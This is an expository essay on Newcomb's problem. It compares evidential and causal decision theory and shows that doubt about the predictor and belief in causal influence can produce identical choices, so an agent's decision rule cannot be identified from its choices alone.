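# Beliefs about Predictors and Causation as Rival Explanations of an Agent's Decision Rule

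## Newcomb's problem, two decision rules and what a choice reveals

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds a sum T, usually $1,000. An opaque box holds either a prize M of $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the agent's choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows all this and knows that the predictor is reliable, but does not know what the forecast was.

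| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column, which seems to decide the matter. But people who take one box nearly always find a million dollars in it, while people who take both nearly always find that box empty, so one-boxing seems better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, this conflict led philosophers to distinguish two decision rules, or ways of turning beliefs and utilities into a choice. They still disagree about which is rational. The philosopher David Lewis, a two-boxer, conceded that pointing to the one-boxers' millions leads only to a standoff, since each side can consistently keep its view.

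An agent's choice in Newcomb's problem depends on its decision rule and on its beliefs about the predictor and about causation. An observer who wants to know which rule the agent follows has to infer both the rule and the beliefs from a single choice.

Two stipulations keep the problem manageable. The first is that the agent cares only about money. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, spells this out: the player plays once, has no stake in how anyone predicts it later, is indifferent to what other players or the predictor end up with, and values every extra dollar equally. (The last condition is a convenience, since one could adjust the sums for a player who cares less about the second million than the first.) Without some such stipulation, an agent might take one box because it dislikes looking greedy, and we would learn little from its choice about its beliefs or its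 rule. The second stipulation is that the agent is certain it is the real player, and not a simulation the predictor is running to make the forecast.

### The two rules

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by expected utility conditional on performing them. For an act A and the possible states of the world S,

V_E(A) = Σ P(S | A) · u(A, S)

Here u(A, S) is the utility of doing A when S holds, and P(S | A) is the probability of S given A, which equals P(A and S) / P(A). An evidential agent treats its own act as evidence about which state holds, and picks the act with the highest expected utility given that evidence.

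The objection to this is that something can be good news without causing a good result. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, you have some reason to expect heads next time, though the first toss does not affect the second. Robert Stalnaker made the point about acts in a 1972 letter, later published as *Letter to David Lewis* (1980). Someone who performs an act only because it is evidence of a desirable state changes the evidence while knowing that the facts stay the same. Stalnaker proposed replacing the probability of the state S given the act A with the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, S would hold."

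Causal decision theory (CDT) is the family of rules that grew from this suggestion. It ranks acts by the outcomes the agent expects them to cause. Lewis's version, from *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), uses dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis K is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do or do not depend causally on what it does now. The agent weighs each act over these hypotheses:

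V_C(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K)

In Newcomb's problem the only thing in doubt is the opaque box, so four hypotheses cover the ground.

| Dependency hypothesis | Opaque box if the agent takes one | Opaque box if the agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed full | full | full |
| Fixed empty | empty | empty |
| Matching | full | empty |
| Reversed | empty | full |

A causal agent can divide its belief among all four hypotheses about whether and how the box's contents depend on its choice. Most versions of the problem suggest assigning all of that belief to the two hypotheses in which the contents don't depend on the choice, because the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty.

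CDT differs from EDT in that the weights P(K) in Lewis's formula are unconditional. If the agent used P(K | A) instead, treating its own act as evidence about which hypothesis is true, the sum would be the same as EDT's, which is why Lewis insisted on unconditional weights. Other formulations of CDT use conditionals like Stalnaker's or more elaborate machinery. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, shows that the main formulations agree whenever there is a definite fact about what each act would lead to. Newcomb's problem meets that condition, so nothing below depends on which of them we use.

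### One test for both rules

Write F for the opaque box being full. One-boxing pays M if F is true and nothing otherwise. Two-boxing pays T for certain, plus M if F is true. For an evidential agent that gives

V_E(one) = M · P(F | one)

V_E(both) = T + M · P(F | both)

One-boxing comes out ahead when M times the difference between the two probabilities is more than T. Call that difference the evidential dependence, D_E: the probability that the box is full given one-boxing, minus the probability that it is full given two-boxing. Dividing through by M, the agent takes one box when

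D_E > T/M

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, uses the same comparison, with .001 standing for the ratio of the thousand to the million.

The causal agent's sum works out in much the same way. If it takes one box, it gets M under "fixed full" and "matching". If it takes both, it gets T for certain and M under "fixed full" and "reversed". "Fixed full" contributes equally to both acts and drops out. What remains is

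D_C = P(matching) − P(reversed)

and the agent takes one box when D_C > T/M. This D_C is the causal dependence, the difference the agent thinks its act would make to the probability of a full box. Sometimes a hypothesis settles only the chance that the box is full, as when the agent thinks it has an imperfect influence on the forecast. D_C is then the average, over the hypotheses, of the difference between the two chances.

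So under both rules, an agent takes one box when D is greater than T/M and is indifferent when the two are equal. An evidential agent uses D_E for D, and a causal agent uses D_C.

If a predictor has accuracy r = 0.99, its forecast matches the agent's choice with probability 0.99, whichever choice the agent makes. Then P(F | one) = 0.99 and P(F | both) = 0.01, so D_E = 0.98, well above the threshold of T/M = 0.001. An evidential agent values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000, so it takes one box.

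It would do so even with a far worse predictor. When accuracy is the same for both choices, D_E is 2r − 1, and the test is met when r exceeds 0.5005. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, derived this threshold for the average of the two accuracies, so it holds even if the predictor is better at spotting one kind of player than the other. An evidential agent can still take both boxes, but at these stakes only if it thinks the predictor is at best barely more accurate than a coin flip.

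A causal agent that believes it cannot influence the contents of the box gives "matching" and "reversed" no weight. Its D_C is therefore 0, which is below any positive T/M. If it thinks the box is as likely to be full as empty, it values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. Changing that probability changes both values equally, so the $1,000 gap remains. Improving the predictor doesn't change the gap either. The timing of the forecast doesn't matter in itself. Lewis points out that the predictor could work during or after the choice, provided that nothing the agent does can affect the result.

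### The same problem as a causal model

A causal model is a set of variables with arrows or equations that show which variables influence which. A causal model of Newcomb's problem makes it easy to see how D_E and D_C differ.

```
disposition ───> prediction ───> box
     │
     └─────────> choice
```

The agent's disposition, meaning whatever inclines it to take one box or two, influences both the predictor's forecast and the agent's choice. The forecast determines what goes in the opaque box. The choice has no causal effect on the forecast or the box's contents. The choice and the contents are correlated because they share a cause.

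*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) compares the two rules using a graph much like this one. An evidential agent conditions on its choice, leaving every arrow in place. It reasons backward that if it takes one box, it is probably the one-boxing type, so the predictor probably saw that, so the box is probably full. A causal agent intervenes on its choice, which means setting it from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. This amounts to deleting the arrow from disposition to choice. An intervention can change only what lies downstream of the variable, so without that arrow the choice carries no information about the disposition or the box's contents.

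Suppose half of all players have a one-boxing disposition, everyone acts on their disposition, and the predictor reads it correctly 99% of the time. The probability of a full box is then 0.99 conditional on one-boxing and 0.01 conditional on two-boxing. If we instead intervene to set the choice, the probability is 0.5 either way, because the intervention doesn't change the mix of dispositions. The same graph and probabilities therefore give D_E = 0.98 and D_C = 0.

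Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, states the causal rule using an expected utility calculated from the probability that each outcome would follow if the agent did the act. This may not improve on Lewis's theory. Schwarz (2017), in *Interventionist Decision Theory Without Interventions*, finds three problems with the approach and suggests that fixing them leads back to roughly what Lewis already had. The two approaches recommend the same choice in Newcomb's problem.

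Estimating the two kinds of dependence also requires different data. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could estimate the probabilities EDT uses by watching similar agents choose and recording what they get. Estimating those for CDT would require a randomized trial that assigned choices to players in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. In the example above, the box would be full 98 percentage points more often for one-boxers than for two-boxers in the observational study, but equally often for both groups in the randomized trial.

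All of this assumes a particular graph, but the graph is one of the agent's beliefs. If the agent's graph has an arrow from choice to prediction, D_C is no longer 0. An agent may also be unsure which graph is right. Stalnaker imagines a man who is deciding whether to smoke and gives equal credence to two explanations of the link with cancer. On the first, a genetic tendency causes both cancer and the sort of nerves that incline people to smoke. On the second, smoking causes cancer. If both explanations account for the same correlation, the man's D_C will be about half his D_E. So causal dependence comes in degrees, and an agent's D_C can lie anywhere between 0 and D_E, or outside that range if the causal and non-causal parts of the correlation have opposite signs.

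### What an observer learns

If an agent takes one box at the usual stakes, an observer learns only that the agent's D is above 0.001. If the agent takes both, the observer learns only that it is 0.001 or less. The choice doesn't show whether this D is evidential or causal, because the test has the same form under both rules.

By asking about enough choices, the observer could measure D as finely as it likes, but this wouldn't show which kind of agent it is observing, because an agent of either kind could have any value of D. The observer could hold M at $1,000,000 and raise T step by step, asking at each step what the agent would do. An agent with D = 0.98 takes one box while T is below $980,000 and both once T is above it. The ratio T/M at which the agent changes its choice is its switch point, which equals D. This assumes that the agent's beliefs about the predictor don't change with the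 stakes. They might, since a player torn between the options could well be harder to predict.

| D | Agent changes over at | Evidential agent with this D | Causal agent with this D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | T = $980,000 | believes r = 0.99 | is certain that its choice influences the forecast, which then comes out right 99% of the time |
| 0.49 | T = $490,000 | believes r = 0.745 | gives that influence an even chance, and otherwise thinks the contents are beyond its control |
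| 0 | never takes one box for any positive T | believes r = 0.5 | is certain that the contents are beyond its control |

The two agents in each row make the same choice at every T, so varying the stakes reveals the size of D but not its kind.

Representation theorems start from an agent's preferences and show that, if these meet certain constraints, some probabilities and utilities exist whose expected utilities agree with them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Joyce proved a very general theorem of this sort in 1999, and it yields either EDT or CDT depending on how one interprets the probabilities in the formula. This also suggests that the difficulty of telling the two rules apart goes beyond a shortage of data on choices in Newcomb's problem, though the theorem does not prove that preferences can never distinguish them.

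Evidence identifies a decision rule when it fits only one of the rules considered. By this standard, choices in Newcomb's problem alone identify neither EDT nor CDT, however many the observer collects. If the observer also knew from some other source that the agent's D_C was 0, seeing it take one box would rule out CDT and leave EDT. (On one view, the two rules differ only in what the agent believes about its own choice, which makes it less clear what there is to identify.) The result would also depend on which rules the observer had considered. Functional decision theory, a more recent rival, has the agent choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including inside the predictor's forecast. MacDermott and colleagues show that it too recommends taking one box. If the observer also considered this rule, one-boxing at D_C = 0 would fit both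 it and EDT.

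## Evidential agents who take both boxes because they doubt the predictor

For a predictor that is equally accurate for both choices, the evidential agent's test for taking one box, D_E > T/M, comes to

r > 1/2 + T/(2M)

At the usual stakes, this threshold is again 0.5005. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (Gardner and Nozick, 1974) reports that, after *Scientific American* ran the puzzle in 1973, a large number of the readers who favored one box had done this calculation and would accept any predictor at least that accurate. The threshold rises with the sure sum, T. If T is $500,000, half of M, the predictor has to be right more than 75% of the time.

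In 1969 Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right with a probability of only 0.6. Neal thinks he was mistaken and that many people would take one. An evidential agent that cares only about money would take one, since it values one-boxing at $600,000 and two-boxing at $401,000. We could explain a preference for both boxes by supposing that the agent doesn't value money in proportion to the amount. But if an extra thousand on top of the million were worth nothing to it, a thousand alone would have to be worth about a third as much as the million.

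Doubt is a more natural explanation. Suppose the agent has credence c that the predictor has accuracy r, and otherwise thinks the predictor is guessing, so that the box is full with some probability g whatever the agent does. If its choice tells it nothing about whether the predictor has any skill, then

P(F | one) = c · r + (1 − c) · g

P(F | both) = c · (1 − r) + (1 − c) · g

The guessing terms cancel when we subtract, which leaves

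D_E = c(2r − 1)

So the agent takes one box when c is greater than T/M divided by 2r − 1.

| Sure sum T | Accuracy needed, if the agent is certain of it | Credence needed in a predictor with r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.5005 | 0.00102 |
| $100,000 | 0.55 | 0.102 |
| $500,000 | 0.75 | 0.510 |
| $900,000 | 0.95 | 0.918 |

At the usual stakes, an agent that sees one chance in 900 that the predictor is as good as advertised should take one box. Doubt therefore explains two-boxing there only if it is nearly total. At T = $500,000 much less is needed, and an agent that thinks it a toss-up whether the predictor has any skill takes both. (A milder doubt would also do at the usual stakes if the agent suspected a trick, in which the predictor rewards the people it expects to take both boxes. Credence in a reversed predictor of this kind offsets credence in an honest one.)

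### What a good record leaves out

Players usually learn how good a predictor is from its hit rate, the share of all its forecasts that were right. But an evidential agent has to know how accurate the predictor is for each choice, which a high hit rate doesn't guarantee. Levi (1978) made this point in *Newcomb's many problems*, first published in 1975. As Neal explains it, Levi took "highly accurate" to mean only that the predictor is usually right overall, so he concluded that Newcomb's problem has no determinate solution as stated.

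Suppose that 990 of 1,000 players take both boxes and that the predictor always forecasts two-boxing. It is right 99% of the time, but it never fills the opaque box, so the ten one-boxers get nothing. P(F | one) and P(F | both) are 0, and so is D_E. An evidential agent that knows this takes both boxes at any stakes.

Stalnaker first reacted to the problem in a similar way, according to a 2018 essay that Neal quotes. He thought that two-boxing was obviously right, that almost everyone would see this, and that a predictor could be about 90% accurate by predicting two-boxing for everyone. He later acknowledged that he was wrong about how people choose. While he held that belief, his taking both boxes wouldn't have been a sign of causal reasoning, because an evidential agent with the same belief would also have taken both.

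A hit rate can mislead even when the predictor makes both kinds of forecast. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, credit Levi with proving that the probability of a choice given the forecast does not fix the probability of the forecast given the choice. Suppose the predictor forecasts one-boxing for 10 players, of whom 9 take one box, and two-boxing for 990, of whom 891 take both. Each kind of forecast is right 90% of the time. But the predictor foresaw only 9 of the 108 players who took one box, so about 8% of one-boxers find the million, compared with 1 in 892 two-boxers. D_E is then about 0.08, not the 0.8 a reader might infer from "90% accurate". An evidential agent would still take one box when T is $1,000, but it would switch to taking both once T exceeded about $82,000, instead of $800,000.

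Neal replies that it is natural to read the problem as specifying the predictor's accuracy given each choice, since this measures its skill regardless of how many players take one box or two. He notes that the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez gives a similar reply to another critic, J. L. Mackie. On this view, Levi's cases are possible, but they aren't what anyone means by Newcomb's problem.

This seems right about the puzzle, but it doesn't show what a given player believes. Someone who has heard only that the predictor is right 99% of the time still needs the record broken down by choice. In the first example above, the record would include ten one-boxers.

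A predictor who makes the same forecast for everyone can still give an evidential agent a reason to take one box. Neal describes a predictor who finds out what most people do and forecasts that for every player. Suppose the players know that the majority is 70% but not which choice it favors. Consider a player who starts out evenly divided about which choice that is and considers herself typical. If she takes one box, she will think that most people probably do the same, and will give a full box a probability of 0.7. If she takes both, she will give it 0.3. Her D_E is therefore 0.4, although the forecast isn't based on anything about her in particular. D_E is 0 in the example of the 990 two-boxers because the agent already knows the forecast.

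### What a player has to believe

Neal lists conditions that a situation must meet to count as a Newcomb problem, and three of them bear on doubt. Condition (i) is that the predictor has the same accuracy R for people who take one box and people who take two, as an outside observer would measure it. Condition (j) is that players believe they know the setup, including R, on evidence strong enough that they ignore the possibility of being mistaken. Condition (k) is that nothing else a player knows should alter her probability that the forecast is right, given her choice. Writing B for everything she knows,

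P(correct | one, B) = P(correct | both, B) = R

Condition (i) can hold while condition (k) fails. Neal imagines that all players randomize, half of them taking one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the groups apart forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the first and two-boxing for everyone in the second. These forecasts are correct for 80% of the people who take one box and 80% of those who take both. But a player who knows that she has settled on 0.8 also knows that her box is full, whichever choice she ends up making. Her D_E is therefore 0, even though the predictor is accurate and she doesn't doubt that it is.

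Doubts about the predictor can concern its record, whether the record applies to the player, or whether the whole story is true.

An agent may doubt the predictor because it thinks the record is false or lucky. Luck is fairly easy to rule out. A correct forecast is 1.98 times as likely from a predictor with r = 0.99 as from one who flips a coin, so each success nearly doubles the odds that the predictor has skill. An agent that began with a credence of one in a million that the predictor has skill would switch to one box at the usual stakes after 11 correct forecasts in a row. At T = $500,000 it would need 21. If the agent instead suspects that the predictor always forecasts two-boxing, correct forecasts of two-boxers won't reduce that suspicion, but a single correct forecast of a one-boxer refutes it.

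Fraud is harder to rule out, because a competent fraud could produce any record. Neal says that a predictor without data would have to begin by deceiving people, perhaps by bribing others to testify that it had predicted their choices correctly. Suppose an agent initially thinks fraud is a thousand times as likely as skill, and that a fraud would fill the box regardless of what the agent chooses. A long flawless record would rule out luck but slightly lower the odds of skill against fraud, since a predictor with r = 0.99 should sometimes miss. The agent's c would stay below 0.001, just short of what one-boxing requires at the usual stakes.

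Most people may not be this suspicious. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, Schwarz (2021) considers a setup in which the player is meant to believe that she has faced the boxes once before, that she has no memory of it, and that her first choice determined what is in them now. He thinks that under suitable circumstances many people would give this a credence above 0.8. If a player gave it a credence of 0.8, and thought she had a 0.9 probability of repeating her earlier choice, her D_E would be 0.64.

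A player can accept the predictor's record and still think she is an exception. Neal points out that this is easy if the predictor is right 90% of the time, because she need only believe that she has an unusual trait, shared by fewer than a tenth of people, that makes its success with others irrelevant to her. This is much harder to believe if the predictor is right 99.99% of the time.

Neal's main example comes from a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger. An oracle named Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, interviews the contestants on a game show. One contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, and Cassandra asked her only about that. The student's classmates have just scoffed at another contestant for taking one box. She takes both, explaining that she can't change what is in the opaque box, and the opaque box turns out to be empty. The story seems meant to mock her, but Neal argues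 that she could have worked out beforehand that the box was empty, from what Cassandra asked and what philosophy students think. Her choice was therefore like the version of the problem with a transparent box, where defenders of EDT and CDT mostly agree on taking both.

So although the student gives a causal reason, an evidential agent in her place would also have taken both boxes, without doubting Cassandra's accuracy. Suppose instead that the student had just arrived from a career in military intelligence and didn't know what her classmates thought. Her choice could then be evidence of what philosophy students do, and so of the forecast, unless she believed that her background set her apart from them.

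An evidential agent who merely feels somewhat unusual will still take only one box at the usual stakes. Neal calculates what a player should believe when a predictor with R = 0.7 sorts people into categories and she knows something about herself that the predictor doesn't. In one case, that fact puts her in a 20% minority, and she has no idea how the minority or the majority tends to choose. Her probability that the forecast is right drops to about 0.56 for either choice, which gives a D_E of 0.12.

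Condition (k) can fail much more badly than this without changing what an evidential agent does. In another of Neal's cases, the player knows that she belongs to one of the predictor's smaller categories and has definite expectations about how people in each category choose. Her probability that the forecast is right is 0.769 if she takes one box and 0.287 if she takes both, so her probability that the box is full is 0.769 if she takes one box and 0.713 if she takes both. Her D_E is 0.056, so she should still take one box unless T is at least $56,000.

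An evidential agent will take both boxes for an extra $1,000 only if she thinks her choice gives her almost no new evidence about the prediction. The philosopher Arif Ahmed suggested that this could happen if the predictor relies on a player's initial inclination and she has already noticed that inclination. Her final choice then adds no further evidence, so EDT agrees with CDT that she should take both boxes. Neal accepts this reasoning but sees little reason to think that the experimental subjects Ahmed was discussing held such beliefs.

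Some readers rejected the scenario itself. Of the first 148 letters that *Scientific American* received about Newcomb's problem, 89 recommended taking one box and 37 recommended both. Another 13 called the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four argued that the predictor could not exist because assuming that it did led to a contradiction. According to Gardner and Nozick, one physicist objected that the predictor would have to gather information faster than light to anticipate everything the player was about to see. Others thought that if decisions were this predictable, there would be no free will and so no real choice.

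Neal disagrees with the skeptics, at least for predictors of moderate accuracy. Such a predictor only needs the frequency of one-boxing to differ enough between kinds of people, as the frequency of most habits does, and it could learn the frequencies by watching a sample of people choose. But a player's disbelief matters even if it is mistaken. If she is standing in front of real boxes, her disbelief lowers her c. If she is answering a hypothetical question, her answer alone doesn't show whether she accepted the stated accuracy or answered as she would if a stranger had told her the story.

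An evidential agent that takes both boxes for any of these reasons is not facing Newcomb's problem as Neal defines it. Doubting the record or the story violates condition (j), and thinking oneself an exception violates condition (k). Neal allows for a few players with odd beliefs, but not if they are the ones following a rule the problem is supposed to test. So EDT can recommend one box in Newcomb's problem even though an evidential agent takes both boxes in a case like this.

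### Testing whether doubt is the reason

If an agent takes both boxes because of doubt, then making the sure sum small enough should change its choice. An agent with c = 0.0005 and r = 0.99 has a D_E of 0.00049. It takes both boxes when T is $1,000, but only one when T is below $490. A causal agent that is certain it can't influence the contents takes both even if T is one cent. The observer could instead raise M to just over $2.04 million, but reducing T is a better test because a bigger prize might make the offer less believable and so lower c.

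Evidence of accuracy should also change the agent's choice if it addresses the agent's actual doubt. If the agent suspects luck, more forecasts of strangers, broken down by choice, are enough. If it suspects fraud, it needs to see the predictor commit to its forecasts before the players choose. If it thinks it is an exception, it needs to see the predictor forecast the agent's own choices. Nozick's 1974 version of the problem includes such evidence, since the predictor has already been right about many of the player's own decisions in other situations.

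A switch to one box would fit the explanation but wouldn't prove that the agent was evidential. A causal agent might also switch if a long enough record persuaded it that choices influence forecasts. A causal agent that remains certain it can't affect the contents never switches, however good the record becomes.

Some evidential agents never switch either. If an agent gives the predictor's skill a credence of exactly 0, no evidence will raise it. A better record also won't change the choice of an agent that believes the forecast depends only on an inclination it has already noticed in itself. Such an agent may think the predictor perfectly accurate and still learn nothing about the forecast from its own choice. The agent that suspects fraud might ignore any number of further successes at the usual stakes, but it would take one box if T were low enough. In practice, the observer can usefully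 lower T only so far, because few agents care enough about a cent for the observer to learn much from their choice.

Persistent two-boxing is therefore evidence that the agent doesn't follow EDT only if the observer has some other reason to think that the agent meets conditions (j) and (k), with R above the threshold. It isn't enough for the agent to agree that the predictor is 99% accurate, because the philosophy student could have agreed to that while knowing that her box was empty.

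## Causal agents who take one box because they think their choice affects the prediction

A causal agent takes one box when D_C > T/M, so to take one box it must give some credence to the "matching" hypothesis that the opaque box is full if it takes one box and empty if it takes both. Nozick recognized this possibility in 1969 but declined, in a note, to consider influence backward in time. He allowed that in some situations such influence might be the only justification for turning down the extra thousand, and added that people who accept that there is no such influence may still feel that, somehow, there is.

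Without the exclusion, the two rules agree. Nozick wrote that if the predictor looks into the future and sees the choice, "there is no problem" and the player takes only the opaque box, a remark that Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, quotes with approval. Leslie (1991) also sees no paradox if the player knows that the choice causes the forecast. According to the philosopher Huw Price, whom the New Statesman (2025) quotes, everyone accepts this. The article's author came to think that quantum mechanics may allow the present to affect the past, and reported a change of mind about Newcomb's problem. A player can switch to one box in this way by changing a belief about causation and leaving the decision rule alone. (The belief has to be quite specific. Backward influence between particles wouldn't help unless it also let a choice of boxes affect a forecast.)

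### How the predictor might do it

Players usually don't know how the predictor works. In *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, Mackie (1977) went through the possible methods of prediction and asked what a player should do in each case.

| Predictor's method | Can the choice affect this box? | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Always puts the prize in, then removes it through a hidden trapdoor if the player takes both | Yes | One box |
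| Makes a forecast that the later choice causes, backward in time | Yes | One box |
| Plays many rounds and forecasts each from the one before | No, but it affects later boxes | One box |
| Reads a character that the player can shape beforehand | No, the forecast is already made | Become a one-boxer before the forecast |
| Reads players in a way that they can systematically fool | No | Look like a one-boxer, then take both |
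| Hypnotizes players into fulfilling the forecast, or has an infallible psychology | No | None, since the player can't act on advice |
| Was lucky, or relies on hypnosis or psychology that a few players can defeat | No | Both boxes |

A trapdoor would work by ordinary causation, so an agent that suspects one has a reason to take one box even if it thinks backward causation is absurd. In the repeated game, an agent that takes one box instead gives up $1,000 now for a gain in the next round. Stipulating that the game is played only once removes that motive, although someone used to dealing with the same people repeatedly might still act on it.

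Mackie thought that causal dependence was what mattered and that the player's choice couldn't affect the box. According to *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation* (Schmidt, 1998), he called backward causation an extravagant assumption and concluded that the game as described "simply cannot occur". But a player facing the boxes can spread its credence over several rows of the table, and every method that lets the choice affect this box adds to its D_C.

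### Saying "Click!"

In 1954, the philosopher Michael Dummett described a case in which it seems sensible to act to bring about something in the past. He imagines finding, over several months, that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it doesn't contain a bill, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would then be rational to keep saying "Click!" so that the letter would turn out not to be a bill. One might object that the envelope already contains a bill or doesn't. Dummett replied that he needn't think the word changes what is in the envelope, because he could think it prevents anyone from having sent a bill the day before.

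Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, turn this into a Newcomb problem by supposing that saying the word costs Dummett tuppence. He is then tuppence better off staying silent, whatever is in the envelope. They expect him to pay anyway.

Dummett changed his account of why he would pay. In 1954 he held that a cause starts a process and its remote effects come later, so saying "Click!" couldn't cause the absence of a bill. He called the relation "quasi-causal". Price and Liu point out that this makes him an evidentialist in modern terms, since he acts on a dependence that he says isn't causal. By 1964, in *Bringing About the Past*, he had dropped the "quasi" and wrote of backward causation. His example was a chief who dances for six days so that the young men of his tribe will be brave on a lion hunt, although the hunt is over after four. If the dancing or the "Click!" is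 a cause, CDT recommends it too.

So far as we know, Dummett would have treated an envelope the same way in 1954 and 1964. By his earlier description, his D_C is 0 and his paying tuppence is evidence that he follows EDT. By the later one, his D_C is high and paying fits both rules. He came to think that the word "cause" mattered little. In 1986 he said that someone who wonders whether to act for the sake of a past event wants to know whether doing so makes sense, and that explaining how we use "cause" doesn't answer that question. An observer therefore can't measure an agent's D_C by checking whether it calls its choice a cause. Price and Liu go further and argue that in such cases nobody can settle the causal facts before settling what it is rational to do.

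Schmidt tells a story in which players have the same difficulty even though they understand the physics. Invisibly small beings measure the particles in people's bodies precisely enough to predict human behavior 24 hours ahead. They leave two cheques on the player's kitchen table, one for £1,000 and another, too small to detect, for either a million pounds or nothing. The first time, the player suspects a prank by a younger sister, takes everything and gets only the £1,000. A year later, after thousands of people have reported the same game and the beings have taught physicists much new science, the player leaves the £1,000 cheque to burn and collects the million.

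By then the player knows that an earlier arrangement of particles caused both the forecast and the choice, as in the graph with disposition at the top. Schmidt still thinks it reasonable for the player to believe that the choice influenced the forecast, because the choice was a means of getting the million. He also imagines a version in which the predictors are tiny robots, programmed to kill one of these beings whenever they foresee the player taking the £1,000, and the player knows this. He thinks a court would hold a player who took the £1,000 responsible for the death. He admits that the choice has no influence on the forecast in some other senses of "cause". But he denies that a common cause rules out such influence, since any two events in a deterministic world have one.

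If Schmidt is right, two players could agree on every physical detail of this story and still disagree about D_C, with one putting it at 0 and the other at 1. Asking them how the predictor works wouldn't reveal the difference.

### How much belief in influence is enough

Suppose a causal agent has credence q that its choice influences the forecast, which then comes out right with probability r. Otherwise, it thinks, the contents don't depend on its choice. If there is influence, taking one box instead of two changes the probability of a full box from 1 − r to r. If there isn't, the change is 0. Averaging over the two possibilities gives

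D_C = q(2r − 1)

The agent takes one box when q is greater than (T/M)/(2r − 1). With r = 0.99 and the usual sums of $1,000 and $1,000,000, q has to be above about 0.00102, or one chance in 980. Mackie preferred a prize of $10,000, which raises the threshold to 0.102.

This formula has the same form as the one for an evidential agent that doubts the predictor, with q in place of c. Compare two agents facing a predictor with r = 0.99:

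- The evidential agent thinks it equally likely that the predictor is skilled and that it is guessing. Its c is 0.5, so its D_E is 0.49.
- The causal agent is sure that forecasts and choices match 99% of the time, but thinks it only an even chance that its choice has anything to do with this. Its q is 0.5, so its D_C is 0.49.

Both agents take one box when T is below $490,000 and two boxes when T is above it. They make the same choice whatever the stakes, although one doubts the predictor's skill and the other doubts its own influence on the prediction.

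The low threshold matters more in practice. To take both boxes for an extra $1,000, a causal agent must be more than 99.89% sure that its choice can't affect the contents by any route, including trapdoors and other tricks. Many people who dismiss backward causation might not be that sure that a stranger's game is honest, so one-boxing at the usual stakes is weak evidence against CDT. It is better evidence at T = $100,000, where a causal agent would take one box only if q, its credence that its choice affects the contents, were at least about 0.1. An evidential agent that trusts the predictor would still take one box. To rule out the causal explanation, the observer then has to establish only that q is below 0.1, which is much easier than establishing that it is below 0.001.

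A good record won't necessarily raise q. Correct forecasts are evidence against luck, but they are just as likely if the predictor has ordinary skill at reading dispositions as if choices influence forecasts, so they don't change the odds between those two explanations. If an agent starts out thinking that ordinary skill is a million times as likely as influence, its q can never exceed about one in a million, however long the record. Its q will reach the threshold only if the agent starts out thinking that influence is at least 1/979 as likely as ordinary skill.

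Evidence about influence itself is harder to find. If players chose by tossing coins after the forecasts were made, the predictor's continued success would be hard to explain by skill at reading people. Nozick's version of the problem rules out this test, because the predictor leaves the opaque box empty whenever it foresees that a player will choose at random. But Nozick also imagines a friend sitting on the far side of the opaque box, which is transparent from there. If such friends reported, game after game, that the contents never changed, a player could rule out trapdoors and late filling. A causal agent whose q rested on those suspicions would then switch to taking both boxes, while one that believed in backward causation would still take one.

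Bostrom's *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (2001) describes a case in which the agent's q depends on what it expects to do. The predictor has either already made its move or is waiting to see what the agent takes before deciding whether to fill the box. A causal agent's D_C is then its credence that the predictor is waiting. But a second forecaster, also with an excellent record, announces that the predictor will wait if the agent takes both boxes and has already moved if the agent takes one.

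A causal agent that leans toward both boxes should now think the predictor is probably waiting, which is a reason to take one. If it leans toward one, it should think the predictor has probably moved, which is a reason to take both. If the announcement is certain to be right, D_C equals the agent's own probability of taking both boxes, and the agent is indifferent when that probability is 0.001. An evidential agent's reasons don't shift in this way, and it takes one box. An observer who asked the causal agent for its q during deliberation could get a different answer each time.

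### Influence that doesn't run backward

An agent can also think its choice affects the prediction without suspecting tricks or believing in backward causation. Spohn's 2012 paper *Reversing 30 years of discussion* argues on such grounds that causal decision theorists should take one box. Ordinary decision models include acts and outcomes but not the decision that produces the act. Spohn's "reflexive" models add the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions as causes of what it does. In Newcomb's problem these causes can come before the prediction, so the real decision comes before it too, and the agent only carries out that decision when it reaches for the boxes.

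```
decision ───> prediction ───> box
   │
   └────────> taking one box or both
```

This is the same graph as before, with a decision in place of the disposition. D_C is 0 if the agent considers intervening on the taking, and 2r − 1 (0.98 for the usual predictor) if it considers intervening on the decision.

Spohn uses the same approach to argue that drinking is rational in the toxin puzzle, in which someone is offered a fortune for intending at midnight to drink an unpleasant toxin the next day. The payment depends only on the intention, so when the time comes there seems to be no reason to drink.

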